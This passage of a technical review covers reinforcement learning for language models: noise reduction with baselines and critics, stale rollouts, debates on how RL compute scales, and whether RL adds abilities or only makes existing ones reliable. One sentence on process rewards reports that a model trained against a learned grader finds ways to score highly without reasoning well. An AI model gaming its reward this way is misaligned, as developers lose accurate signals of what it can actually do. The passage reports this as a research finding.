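The easiest way to reduce noise is to subtract a baseline, such as the group's average reward in GRPO. If the baseline equals the pass rate $p$, the variance from each irrelevant token falls from $p$ to $p(1-p)$. The baseline therefore helps least on the hardest problems, removing 90% of this variance at a pass rate of 90%, half at 50%, and only 1% at 1%.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses a second network, known as a value function or critic, to estimate the chance of success at each point in a rollout. Suppose it estimates an agent's chances at 50% at the start, 70% after the agent finds the faulty line of code, and 20% after the agent deletes the wrong file. The training program can then reward the tokens the agent wrote to find the fault and penalise those it wrote to delete the file, even though both belong to the same failed rollout.

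However, critics make mistakes, and a larger batch doesn't average these out as it does random noise. Wei and colleagues describe the trade-off by how closely an update points in the direction of the true gradient, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

$$\text{expected alignment}\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

Here $B$ is the number of rollouts, $\nu$ is the noise scale and $c$ is the alignment that an unlimited batch would reach. Suppose a critic cuts the noise scale from 10,000 to 1,000 but lowers $c$ from 1 to 0.8. With 100 rollouts, the alignment is 0.24 with the critic and 0.10 without it. With 100,000 rollouts, it is 0.80 with the critic and 0.95 without it. The two methods give equal alignment at 15,000 rollouts.

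Their training runs showed a similar pattern. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal, using GRPO or PPO. With 128 or 512 rollouts per update, PPO scored up to 5.9 percentage points higher. With 2,048, the two were within 0.6 points. PPO with 128 rollouts per update matched GRPO with 512 and used about a quarter of the computing time (91 GPU hours against 342). The terminal results come from one training run per setting. The critic also had access to the hidden tests that determined the reward, so a critic without that access might do worse. In the control tasks, a critic used only as a baseline did almost as well as one that also assigned some credit step by step.

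Process rewards are another way of assigning credit. A grader, usually a trained model, scores each step of the reasoning as well as the final answer. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao and colleagues found that GRPO did somewhat better with step-by-step scores than with a single score at the end. But DeepSeek-AI gave up on process rewards while developing R1, for three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels were unreliable and human labelling was too slow to scale up. And a model that trains against a learned grader finds ways to get high scores without reasoning well, so developers must keep retraining the grader. This last risk is smaller with a critic, because the final reward still comes from the actual result.

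### Making success more common

Developers can also reduce noise by choosing problems the model solves some of the time. Li and colleagues estimated each problem's pass rate and sampled more of those near 50%. Their training set of 4,853 problems came from a collection of about 17,000. They didn't train on unfiltered problems for comparison, so their results don't show how much the selection helped. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) proposes a similar approach to task length, with the number of turns an agent may take depending on its competence.

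Another option is to make more attempts at each problem. Li and colleagues cite BroRL, a method that raised the group size from 16 to 512 attempts. At a pass rate of 1%, this lowers the chance that every attempt in a group fails from 85% to 0.6%, but the group takes 32 times as much compute.

Hints can raise the pass rate on problems that would otherwise be too hard. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) added two worked examples to half of the training prompts at first, then reduced this share to zero by the end of training, so that the model had to learn to solve problems without them. They tested the method on Q, a programming language used in finance that appears in little public code. The starting model solved none of the test problems, despite extra pretraining on Q. After ordinary GRPO, 89% of its programs were valid Q but only 5.0%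 solved the problem. Adding the worked examples during training raised the success rate to 26.3%.

On five reasoning puzzles, the examples improved GRPO's results for both models tested. With RLOO, another policy-gradient method, the results were mixed. Accuracy rose from 20% to 67% at sorting words but fell from 8.7% to 1.7% at rearranging grids of numbers. Agashe and colleagues suggest that RLOO's updates are noisier, which would explain why it gained more on some tasks. Worked examples also contain information that a pass-or-fail reward can't provide, so part of the gain may come from imitation rather than reduced noise.

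A model can also write its own hints. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) first used RL to train a model to break maths problems into simpler questions, rewarding it when the questions led to at least one correct solution. They then trained a second model to solve the problems. Whenever its average reward on a problem was low, it tried again with the simpler questions in its prompt. They kept some of the correct solutions from these attempts and trained the model to produce them without the hints. This is a form of self-distillation, because the model learns from what it can already do with help. Chen and colleagues report better results than with standard RL on a range of maths tests. They also found that some hinted solutions were careless about cases the hints didn't cover, and that imitating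 these directly could make the model worse.

Written feedback could work the same way. After a program fails a test, the training system could add the error message to the model's prompt and recompute the probability the model gives each token of the failed attempt. The model with the error message would then act as the teacher in on-policy distillation, grading its earlier attempt token by token. This would assign credit much more precisely than one score for the whole attempt, as would training the model to predict what its commands return. But the model's grades will be wrong if it misunderstands what the error message implies.

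### Why stale rollouts do so much damage

The policy gradient is calculated as if the current model had generated every rollout. But developers often use one program to generate text and another to train the model, and small differences in rounding give the same token slightly different probabilities in each. Some rollouts are also stale, meaning that they come from an older version of the model, because long tasks finish at different times and waiting for the slowest would leave expensive hardware idle. In Wei and colleagues' terminal experiments, generating rollouts took about 80% of GRPO's computing time.

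The standard correction weights each rollout by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. This removes the bias but adds an enormous amount of noise, because the weight of a complete rollout is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, so small differences build up. If the ratios vary randomly by about 1% per token, the weight of a 10,000-token rollout will typically be off by a factor of 2.7 in either direction. At 3% per token, the typical factor is 20. A few rollouts then dominate the average. If the logarithms of the weights follow a normal distribution, a batch with 1% variation is only as useful as a fresh batch 37% of its size. With 3% variation, 8,000 rollouts are about as useful as one fresh rollout.

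Developers therefore apply the correction token by token and limit or discard extreme ratios. Wei and colleagues ignored tokens whose ratio was below 0.5 or above 5, and didn't use rollouts more than four versions old. These limits reduce the noise but leave some bias, which larger batches can't remove.

Millidge finds this sensitivity puzzling because earlier game-playing programs could learn from large stores of old experience. He speculates that a program starting from nothing has so much to learn that an update in a slightly wrong direction still helps, and its main problem is noise. He suggests that a pretrained language model is already so finely tuned that most changes make it worse, and even a small bias can push it away from what it has learned.

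This may be part of the answer, but the programs also used different methods. Many Atari programs, including Agent57, learned to estimate the value of each possible action, and a program can learn these estimates from games played by any of its versions. Policy-gradient methods depend much more on fresh experience, in games as well as in language. RL on language models combines policy-gradient methods with rollouts of thousands of tokens, so some sensitivity would be likely even without Millidge's explanation.

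## What has been measured when RL compute is scaled up

Counting bits and measuring noise can show that RL is inefficient, but training curves are needed to show how much a model improves when a company uses ten times as much compute for RL. The leading companies publish few of these curves. In October 2025, Ord used two from OpenAI in *How Well Does RL Scale?* to argue that RL had nearly run out of improvements that take little compute.

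### What Ord reads from OpenAI's charts

The first chart accompanied o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. One panel plots accuracy on AIME problems against the compute spent on RL. The other plots it against inference compute, which the model uses to answer, mainly by writing a longer chain of reasoning. OpenAI left the numbers off both logarithmic compute axes, but Ord judges that each covers almost exactly a hundredfold increase. Over that range, extra inference raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while extra RL raised it from roughly 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute.

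This estimate extends the line well beyond the first chart, but the second chart, which OpenAI showed at the launch of o3, supports it. There, accuracy on another version of the AIME rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute across the two models. The estimate also doesn't depend much on how the lines are extended, since the two charts give figures between about 4,000 and 11,000 whether the lines are straight or the middle part of an S-shaped curve.

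It is less clear that the charts separate RL from inference. Ord had found earlier that when RL turns a base model into a reasoning model, most of the gain comes from the model's new ability to use much longer chains of thought, about 30 times longer in his example. If o1's answers grew longer during training, part of the gain in the RL panel is due to inference. But the model could use the extra inference only because of RL, so the gains in the inference panel are partly due to RL too.

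Ord also compares finished models. o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1, so by his rule it should have gained about as much as o1 would from writing three times as many tokens. OpenAI's charts roughly match this. o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match its scores on tests of software repair and graduate-level science. This fits the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, but that is an assumption. The models may also have differed in their pretraining and RL tasks.

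The next step is to compare RL with pretraining. Each jump from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Ord cites two estimates, by Jones in 2021 and by the research organisation Epoch AI, that inference compute must grow about 1,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in training. That is one and a half times as many tenfold increases, and RL needs twice as many again:

$$10^{\,2\times1.5\times2}=10^{6}.$$

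By this calculation, RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match one GPT generation. Ord calls this an educated guess, and it is much less well supported than the figure of 10,000. The uncertain numbers are in the exponent, so small errors in them change the result a lot. If the last factor were 1.5 instead of 2, the result would be about 30,000. If the middle factor were also 1.25 instead of 1.5, it would be under 6,000. Jones's estimate comes from AlphaZero-style programs playing a board game, and the RL figure comes from a maths contest. Neither measures the broad improvement that came with each new GPT model.

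Ord's argument about total training compute is stronger, because it depends less on these conversions. Expanding RL added little to the total at first because companies started with so little of it. If o1's RL used 1% as much compute as its pretraining and o3's used 10%, the tenfold increase raised the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Once RL and pretraining use equal amounts, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by $(1+10)/(1+1)=5.5$, and later ones by nearly ten. Ord estimated that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the total. He thought that a further tenfold increase might bring one more jump beyond GPT-5, and that scaling RL after that would require large increases in total compute.

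### Why the curve might be shallow

Ord thought that such poor scaling fitted RL's shortage of information per unit of compute. A commenter pointed out that a constant inefficiency can't make the curve shallower. Suppose performance rises as $a+b\log C$, where $C$ is compute, and a less efficient method needs $k$ times as much compute for every result. Its curve is

$$a+b\log(C/k)=(a-b\log k)+b\log C.$$

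The curve is lower, but each tenfold increase in compute still adds the same amount. The slope is shallower only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on.

Growing rollouts could have this effect. In DeepSeek's R1 work, the average response grew roughly linearly, from about 500 tokens to 9,000 over some 8,000 training steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. If performance depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, the slope against compute is then half what it would be with constant-length rollouts. More generally, if length grows as the $k$-th power of the number of steps, the slope is divided by $k+1$.

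Ord agreed that the information argument had the wrong mathematical form to explain the whole effect. Linear growth in length explains only a factor of two in the slope, but his millionfold figure requires a factor of three (six tenfold increases instead of two). The commenter guessed that the true factor is between 1.5 and 2, which would mean 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute for a GPT-sized jump. Neither accounted for longer rollouts making the updates noisier, which could make the slope even shallower.

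The commenter also expected the slope to recover somewhat as companies built more tasks. A model trained on too few tasks begins to overfit, so additional compute improves its scores on other tests less. While RL was cheap, companies could expand compute more easily than they could build new tasks. As compute becomes the larger expense, it makes sense to spend more on tasks as well.

### Better methods and cheaper answers

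In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI accepts that scaling inference often improves performance more than scaling RL on tasks a model can already do. But it doubts Ord's figure of 10,000, because the figure rests on a few points from charts with unlabelled axes and outsiders don't know how OpenAI ran the training. Epoch AI also argues that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it was a small part of the cost, and that methods and tasks have probably improved since. It cites a study in which a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. If the slope of OpenAI's curve doubled, 100 times more RL compute would achieve what Ord thought would take 10,000 times more. But the study used much less compute than o1 or o3, so it shows only that the slope can change.

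*DEEPRUBRIC* (June 2026) also suggests that RL training could be made more efficient. It describes training an agent to research questions and write reports, using a detailed scoring guide built from the evidence for each question. The agent reached competitive results in 140 RL steps, compared with 1,900 for an earlier open agent, and used about a thirteenth of the GPU hours. The developers credit the more informative reward, which would make sense if RL needs so much compute largely because its rewards carry little information. The two projects also differed in other ways, including their training questions, so the reward may not explain all of the improvement.

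Epoch AI also argues that the cost of using models falls quickly. Ord worried that gains from longer reasoning have to be paid for with every answer, whereas a company pays for training once. According to Epoch AI, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall very roughly five to ten times a year, but warns that benchmarks overstate the abilities of small models trained to imitate larger ones. If the trend holds, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it could cost $500 to $2,000 two years later.

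This is a good reply to the worry that expensive reasoning will stay expensive. It has much less bearing on RL at the frontier, because part of the fall in cost comes from distillation, and someone has to pay to train the stronger model first.

### Runs designed to measure scaling

The study with the steeper slope is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU hours on RL experiments, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and about 53,000 maths problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems and tested the model on them every 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted the curve

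$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $R(C)$ is the pass rate after compute $C$, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and a larger $B$ means a steeper rise. The table gives their results for several versions of their recommended method, ScaleRL. The last column follows from the formula.

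| Run | Ceiling $A$ | $B$ | $C_{\text{mid}}$ (GPU hours) | GPU hours for 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 | about 8,000 |
| Longer rollouts (up to 32,000 tokens) | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 | about 36,000 |
| Larger batch (2,048 instead of 768) | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 | about 40,000 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 | about 16,000 |

When $B$ is 1.92, a model needs only ten times as much compute to go from 10% to 90% of its total gain. Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts would correspond to a $B$ of about 0.3 if accuracy could range from 0 to 100%. So the gains in these runs came much faster than Ord's rule would suggest, but they also levelled off much sooner.

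Khatri and colleagues' longest run used the larger batch and lasted 100,000 GPU hours. A curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half. This test was easier than it sounds, because according to the fitted curve the model had already made 93% of the total gain it would ever make by the halfway point, and 98% by the end. Doubling the compute again would add less than 2% of that gain. The choice of curve still mattered, because a power law, which researchers usually fit to pretraining, predicted from the same data that the pass rate would eventually reach 100%.

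The ceiling applies to one model, one method and one set of problems, and developers can change all three. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the method. Longer rollouts and larger batches slowed early gains but raised the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues warn that a method that looks better in a short run can therefore be worse in a long one. Many other choices, such as how to scale the advantages, mostly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. The larger model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of its RL compute.

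The model also went through the same problems many times, so a lack of new ones may partly explain its ceiling. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, training for more than about one pass through 9,000 examples brought no benefit and could even make the agent worse, but the agent continued to improve when the developers doubled the number of examples. OpenAI's steady gains over a 10,000-fold increase are easier to understand if the company was adding tasks and improving its methods during that increase. Its curve would then be made up of the rising parts of several shorter curves.

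Over a limited range, researchers can't easily distinguish a curve that will level off from one that won't. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and fitted the results with both Khatri and colleagues' curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When training continued to 350 steps, nearly twice the compute, a model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on maths and programming began to level off. Predictions from the 200-step fits were reliable for maths and for the average score, but less so for programming and planning. A straight stretch in OpenAI's charts is therefore weak evidence about what happens after it. Cheng and colleagues also mention that Meta reported a similar straight line for its Muse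 Spark model in April 2026, though for scores on the training tasks.

### How pretraining changes the return from RL

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested how pretraining and RL interact, whereas Ord compares them as if each had its own fixed rate of return. The researchers pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, fine-tuned them on artificial chains of reasoning written as chess moves, and then trained them on chess puzzles with GRPO. They tried 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

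Models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of RL. Models that had seen more pretraining data also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and this gain had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on maths, starting RL from 14 different points in its pretraining. If this holds for much larger models, Ord's slope describes RL on the base models OpenAI had at the time, and a better base model would give a steeper one.

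The results also bear on how companies should divide compute between pretraining and RL. For a chess model with 20 million parameters, RL's share of compute in the best-performing runs rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. A formula fitted to all the runs put the best share at about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. When the model had little pretraining, its weakness limited what RL could achieve. As pretraining continued, it brought smaller improvements, and RL became the better use of compute. The test puzzles closely resembled those in RL training, which favours RL. When Shen and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, RL helped much less, and more pretraining was often the better choice.

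The choice of measure can also affect how smooth scaling looks. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained small networks from scratch on two video games. The average score was hard to predict at larger scales because a game's points don't rise evenly with skill. They then rated the agents like chess players, counting a win when one agent outscored another on the same level. These ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the trend held when they increased compute up to a hundredfold. Each tenfold increase added 241 rating points in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual chess scale, an agent with ten times the compute would beat its predecessor on about 80% of levels. RL can therefore produce steady improvement over a wide range of compute, although these agents had no pretraining. In one of the games, the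 best network size didn't grow smoothly with compute, and Zheng and colleagues doubt that every RL task follows a scaling law.

### How much compute companies spend on RL

DeepSeek used about 100,000 GPU hours for R1-Zero's RL, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on V3.2 says the budget for all training after pretraining was more than 10% of the pretraining cost.

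Shares like these depend on whether compute is measured in chip-hours or operations, because chips perform fewer operations per hour in RL. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their maximum speed in pretraining and 5–20% in RL. At the middle of both ranges, a chip performs half as many operations per hour in RL as in pretraining, so R1-Zero's share would be about 1.9% when measured in operations. The number of training steps is even less informative, since a step can be any size. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) reports that one model needed only 200 RL steps, while V3.2 had thousands.

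*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a 32-billion-parameter open model, gives training times. Training after pretraining took about nine days, and the final RL runs for the first version took about five of them, with at least a day lost to instability. Pretraining still accounted for most of the GPU hours. The developers say they had to run each later stage several times to find good settings because they had less theory to guide them, so counting only the final run understates how much compute RL takes.

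Two companies appear to have gone much further. xAI's launch video for Grok 4 in July 2025 included a chart that, as Ord reads it, shows about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that Cursor, which makes programming software, used more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pretrain the base model. Cursor had increased RL twentyfold on the same base. Digital Applied also claims that RL and other later training now exceed pretraining at the leading laboratories generally. One programming model is weak evidence for this, because RL can exceed pretraining when the base model took little compute to pretrain.

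Estimates for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are mostly informed guesses. OpenAI has said that RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, but the share can't be calculated from that without a starting figure. Ord guessed in October 2025 that none of the three had quite reached equality. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis, wrote in January that the laboratories were focusing on scaling up RL and that this was producing the major gains. They may well be right, but this is their judgement, not a disclosure by the laboratories.

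### Progress since Ord's forecast

Frontier models have continued to improve quickly in 2026, so the general slowdown that Ord's conclusion suggested has not appeared. He had argued that pretraining had stalled and RL was nearly exhausted, which left inference as the only way to turn more compute into better performance. Continued progress is evidence against that overall picture, but it doesn't show that the return on RL compute is better than he estimated, because the progress could have come from larger base models, better RL tasks or longer reasoning.

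The few figures from companies are compatible with his estimate. Meta's results follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute, as he assumed, so each equal gain takes several times as much compute as the one before. Cursor's twentyfold increase shows that at least one company found RL worth paying for after it had become a larger expense than pretraining, though for a model that does only one kind of work. A clear test would need an RL curve from a frontier developer, with numbers on its axes, that continues well past the point where RL uses as much compute as pretraining.

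Ord's forecast was mainly about progress from using more compute, and it gave little weight to progress from using compute more efficiently. An improvement like the one in *DEEPRUBRIC*, which cut GPU hours about thirteenfold, is worth slightly more than one of his tenfold increases in compute, at no extra cost. Even if he is right about how much performance improves as compute grows, companies could keep improving their models this way for years, provided they keep finding such savings at the scale of their largest runs.

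## Whether RL adds abilities or draws out existing ones

RL can raise a model's score without teaching it to do anything new. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, and RL raises this to ninety. The model is now far more useful, but RL may only have made it more reliable. If RL never does more than this, its gains will end once the model consistently finds the best solutions the base model could already produce. Pretraining would then determine whether those solutions are above human level.

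### Counting attempts

Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

This measures reliability when $k$ is 1, but as $k$ grows, it comes closer to measuring whether the model can solve the problem at all. If RL has added abilities, the RL model should stay ahead of its base model no matter how many attempts each gets.

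Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RL usually doesn't add new reasoning abilities. In maths, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and four Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that had gone straight from pretraining to RL. The RL models did better when given one attempt at each problem. But when the models were given tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and overtook them on every maths benchmark. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts. One of the stronger RL models was nearly 30% ahead on a single attempt and still lost its lead. During RL, the share of problems solved in one attempt rose, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. The paper won a runner-up award for best paper at the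 NeurIPS conference.

Shao and colleagues had noticed the same pattern in 2024 while developing GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports it for two smaller Qwen models, even on the problems used for training.

A small example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each in 5% of its attempts. After RL, the model solves the first 90% of the time but the second only 0.1% of the time. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%. But with 100 attempts, the base model averages 99% and the RL model 55%, because the RL model still rarely solves the second problem. The base model takes the lead at 14 attempts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that the curves cross because RL pushes some problems towards certain success and others towards failure.

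A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by guessing. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one 23% of the time in 256 attempts and 64% of the time in 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the base models' rarest successes. They found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 very hard school maths problems that a base model had solved, and for five of six AIME problems, after leaving out an unclear case. These samples are small, but the pattern also appeared in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

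A better objection is that pass@k depends on variety as well as ability. A model that tries the same approach every time gains little from extra attempts, even if its approach is better than anything the base model would try. Readers also noticed that the result was weaker when the test problems came from a different source than the training problems. In those tests, some RL models were still ahead at 256 attempts, and the base model overtook the last of them between 512 and 1,024 attempts.

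### Getting RL's results without RL

If RL only makes a model's good solutions more likely, a better way of choosing among the base model's outputs should work just as well. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by sampling from

$$\pi(y) \propto p(y)^{\alpha},$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability that the base model gives to a complete solution $y$, and $\alpha$ is greater than 1.

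This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose 60% of a model's solutions begin one way and then split evenly among six versions, each with a probability of 10%. The other 40% begin another way and continue identically. At a temperature of 0.25, the model chooses the first opening 84% of the time. If the probabilities of complete solutions are raised to the fourth power instead, it chooses the second opening 98% of the time. The method therefore favours openings that lead to a single solution with a high probability.

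Nobody can calculate these probabilities for every possible solution, so Karan and Du's program approximates them. It writes a draft, regenerates the text from a random point, and decides whether to keep the new version based on the probabilities the base model assigns to the two versions. Karan and Du report that this method matches RL, and sometimes beats it, when each gives a single answer, even though the method uses no training and no way of checking answers. Among later versions, *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed, and *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) reports better results from regenerating at points where the model's prediction of what comes next is uncertain.

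Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, got much weaker results from Karan and Du's sampling method, which recovered only a small part of what RL added. They used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and limited every method to 8,192 tokens. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the sampling method raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RL raised it to 84.4%. On the harder AIME, the sampling method did no better overall than taking the most likely token each time. It also left more answers unfinished, so a longer limit might help.

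A different intervention recovered nearly all of it. Zhang and colleagues ran the base model and the RL model side by side on the same text. They used the RL model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, and let the base model write the rest. The table gives accuracy on a single attempt at 120 AIME problems.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
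| Same opening, with the base model's own top choice wherever the models differ | 14.7% |
| RL model's choice wherever the models differ | 18.4% |
| RL model | 19.3% |

The program took only about 4% of its tokens from the RL model but recovered 90% of the gain. The RL model always began with "Alright", and borrowing that word alone recovered about a third of the gain. The base model often started calculating immediately, so this opening probably led it into a more careful style. The later borrowed tokens mattered more, and fixed rules for inserting words like "Wait" did not replace them.

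The experiment also supports the objection about variety. Across 16 responses to a problem, the base model averaged 15.6 different openings and the RL model averaged 3.2. With 256 attempts, the combined system solved 67.5% of the problems and the RL model solved 61.4%. What the RL model had learned was still useful at large $k$ once the base model supplied the variety, so a low pass@256 doesn't show that RL taught a model nothing.

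Venhoff and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by examining the networks' internals. They argue that a base model can already carry out the steps that long reasoning needs, such as backtracking or checking an assumption, and that RL mainly teaches it when to use them. Byrnes also cites a study in which a majority vote among copies of a base model with randomly altered weights gave results comparable to RL. Voting improves RL models too, as it did with R1-Zero, so that comparison needs care.

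Together, these results make it likely that RL on small models works mostly with what the base model already has. But knowing when to use it may be a large part of a skill. Solutions average about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is about 250 borrowed choices, and each one changes everything the base model writes afterwards. Similarly, a chess beginner knows every move that a grandmaster makes but lacks the judgement to choose among them.

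### Twenty steps in a row

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct claim that RL can add abilities. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks. They report that on some tasks the starting model failed every attempt, while the RL model succeeded every time. But their graphs stop at 256 attempts, so the starting model may have had a small chance of solving those tasks.

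Byrnes doubts that such results show new ways of solving problems, and he gives an example that explains much of the disagreement. Suppose a task requires 20 correct steps in a row. If the base model gets each step right 10% of the time, and RL raises this to 95%, the chances of completing the task are

$$0.1^{20}=10^{-20} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.95^{20}\approx 0.36.$$

At a million attempts per second, the base model would take about three million years on average to succeed once. The RL model succeeds about once in three attempts. Yet RL has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already take.

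For anyone who needs the task done, this is clearly a new ability, since no realistic amount of sampling would get the result from the base model. But "new ability" is misleading as a description of what the model learned. The base model could already produce each step, just not reliably. If a program could check each step, the base model would need about ten attempts per step, or 200 in all.

The example also helps explain why the experiments seem to conflict. In a few hundred attempts at a short maths problem, the base model has a fair chance of getting everything right at least once, so it catches up with the RL-trained model, but it never gets a long chain of steps entirely right. Pass@k can therefore make the same kind of improvement look like mere reliability on one test and a new ability on another.

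Wang and colleagues tested the idea with invented systems of algebra that couldn't have appeared in the models' pretraining data. In one, each element is three letters, and combining two elements means adding the positions of their letters in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. With A as 0, combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by RL on single operations only, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations. Before training, the models had failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of those problems at least 12.5% of the time, and their average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%. A model's success rate on a whole expression closely followed the product of its success rates on the separate steps.

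This is good evidence that RL on short tasks can make long ones possible. It is weaker evidence against Yue and colleagues, because a model that fails 128 times may still be able to solve the problem. In Wang and colleagues' example, a task has five steps that each succeed 30% of the time, so the whole task succeeds 0.24% of the time. A model with that success rate would have a 73% chance of failing all 128 attempts, but a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. Yue and colleagues sometimes allowed 1,024 attempts, so they would probably have counted the problem as solvable by the model.

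Training on single operations also avoided a difficulty that the 20-step example leaves out. If developers rewarded only the completed 20-step task, the model would never succeed and RL would have nothing to reinforce. They would have to start with short tasks and lengthen them as the model improves. Once the model gets each step right half the time, it completes about 3% of five-step tasks. At 80% per step, it completes about 1% of 20-step tasks, which gives RL enough successes to reinforce.

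The main dispute is how far this process can go. A commenter on Yue and colleagues' paper argued that turning rare successes into reliable ones would soon reach a limit, even if that limit is much higher for long tasks than for short ones. Another replied that making a success reliable is a very large achievement if it was rare enough to begin with. Each round of RL starts from the model the last round produced, so solutions that were once almost impossible can become common enough to reward. Reliability alone could take a model past people on some tasks, since people also make mistakes in long chains of reasoning. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 37% of 100-step tasks, compared with 0.6% for a model at 95%. But greater reliability doesn't help with a task that needs a step the model never takes.

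### Problems beyond the model's reach

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to supply those missing steps. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find the ones at the edge of its ability. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the solutions, ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the process twice.

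Across five models and three sets of maths problems, the new method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The base models had failed 538 problems in all 256 attempts, and the new method made 226 of these solvable. The number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, so the models must also have become unable to solve 38 problems they could solve before.

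The average change from ordinary RL was small, but the effect varied widely between models. RL raised pass@256 for Qwen3-8B on all three tests, by up to 24 points, and lowered it for a Llama model on all three, by up to 18. Yue and colleagues' result therefore does not hold for every model, even among models of similar size.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from RL. The teacher's solutions are imitation data, and Cai and colleagues did not test a model that received them but not the RL that followed. Their starting models also scored suspiciously low. One of them, a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had already trained to reason, scored 0% on its first attempt at the 2024 AIME, far below the score DeepSeek reported. The test settings may have lowered its score, for example by cutting off long answers. If so, some of the gain may come from learning to finish before the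 cutoff.

### Starting RL early

The order of training could matter too. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They then gave each copy RL, supervised fine-tuning, or fine-tuning followed by RL. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised accuracy on school maths problems from about 2% to 18%, although the model never saw a worked solution during RL.

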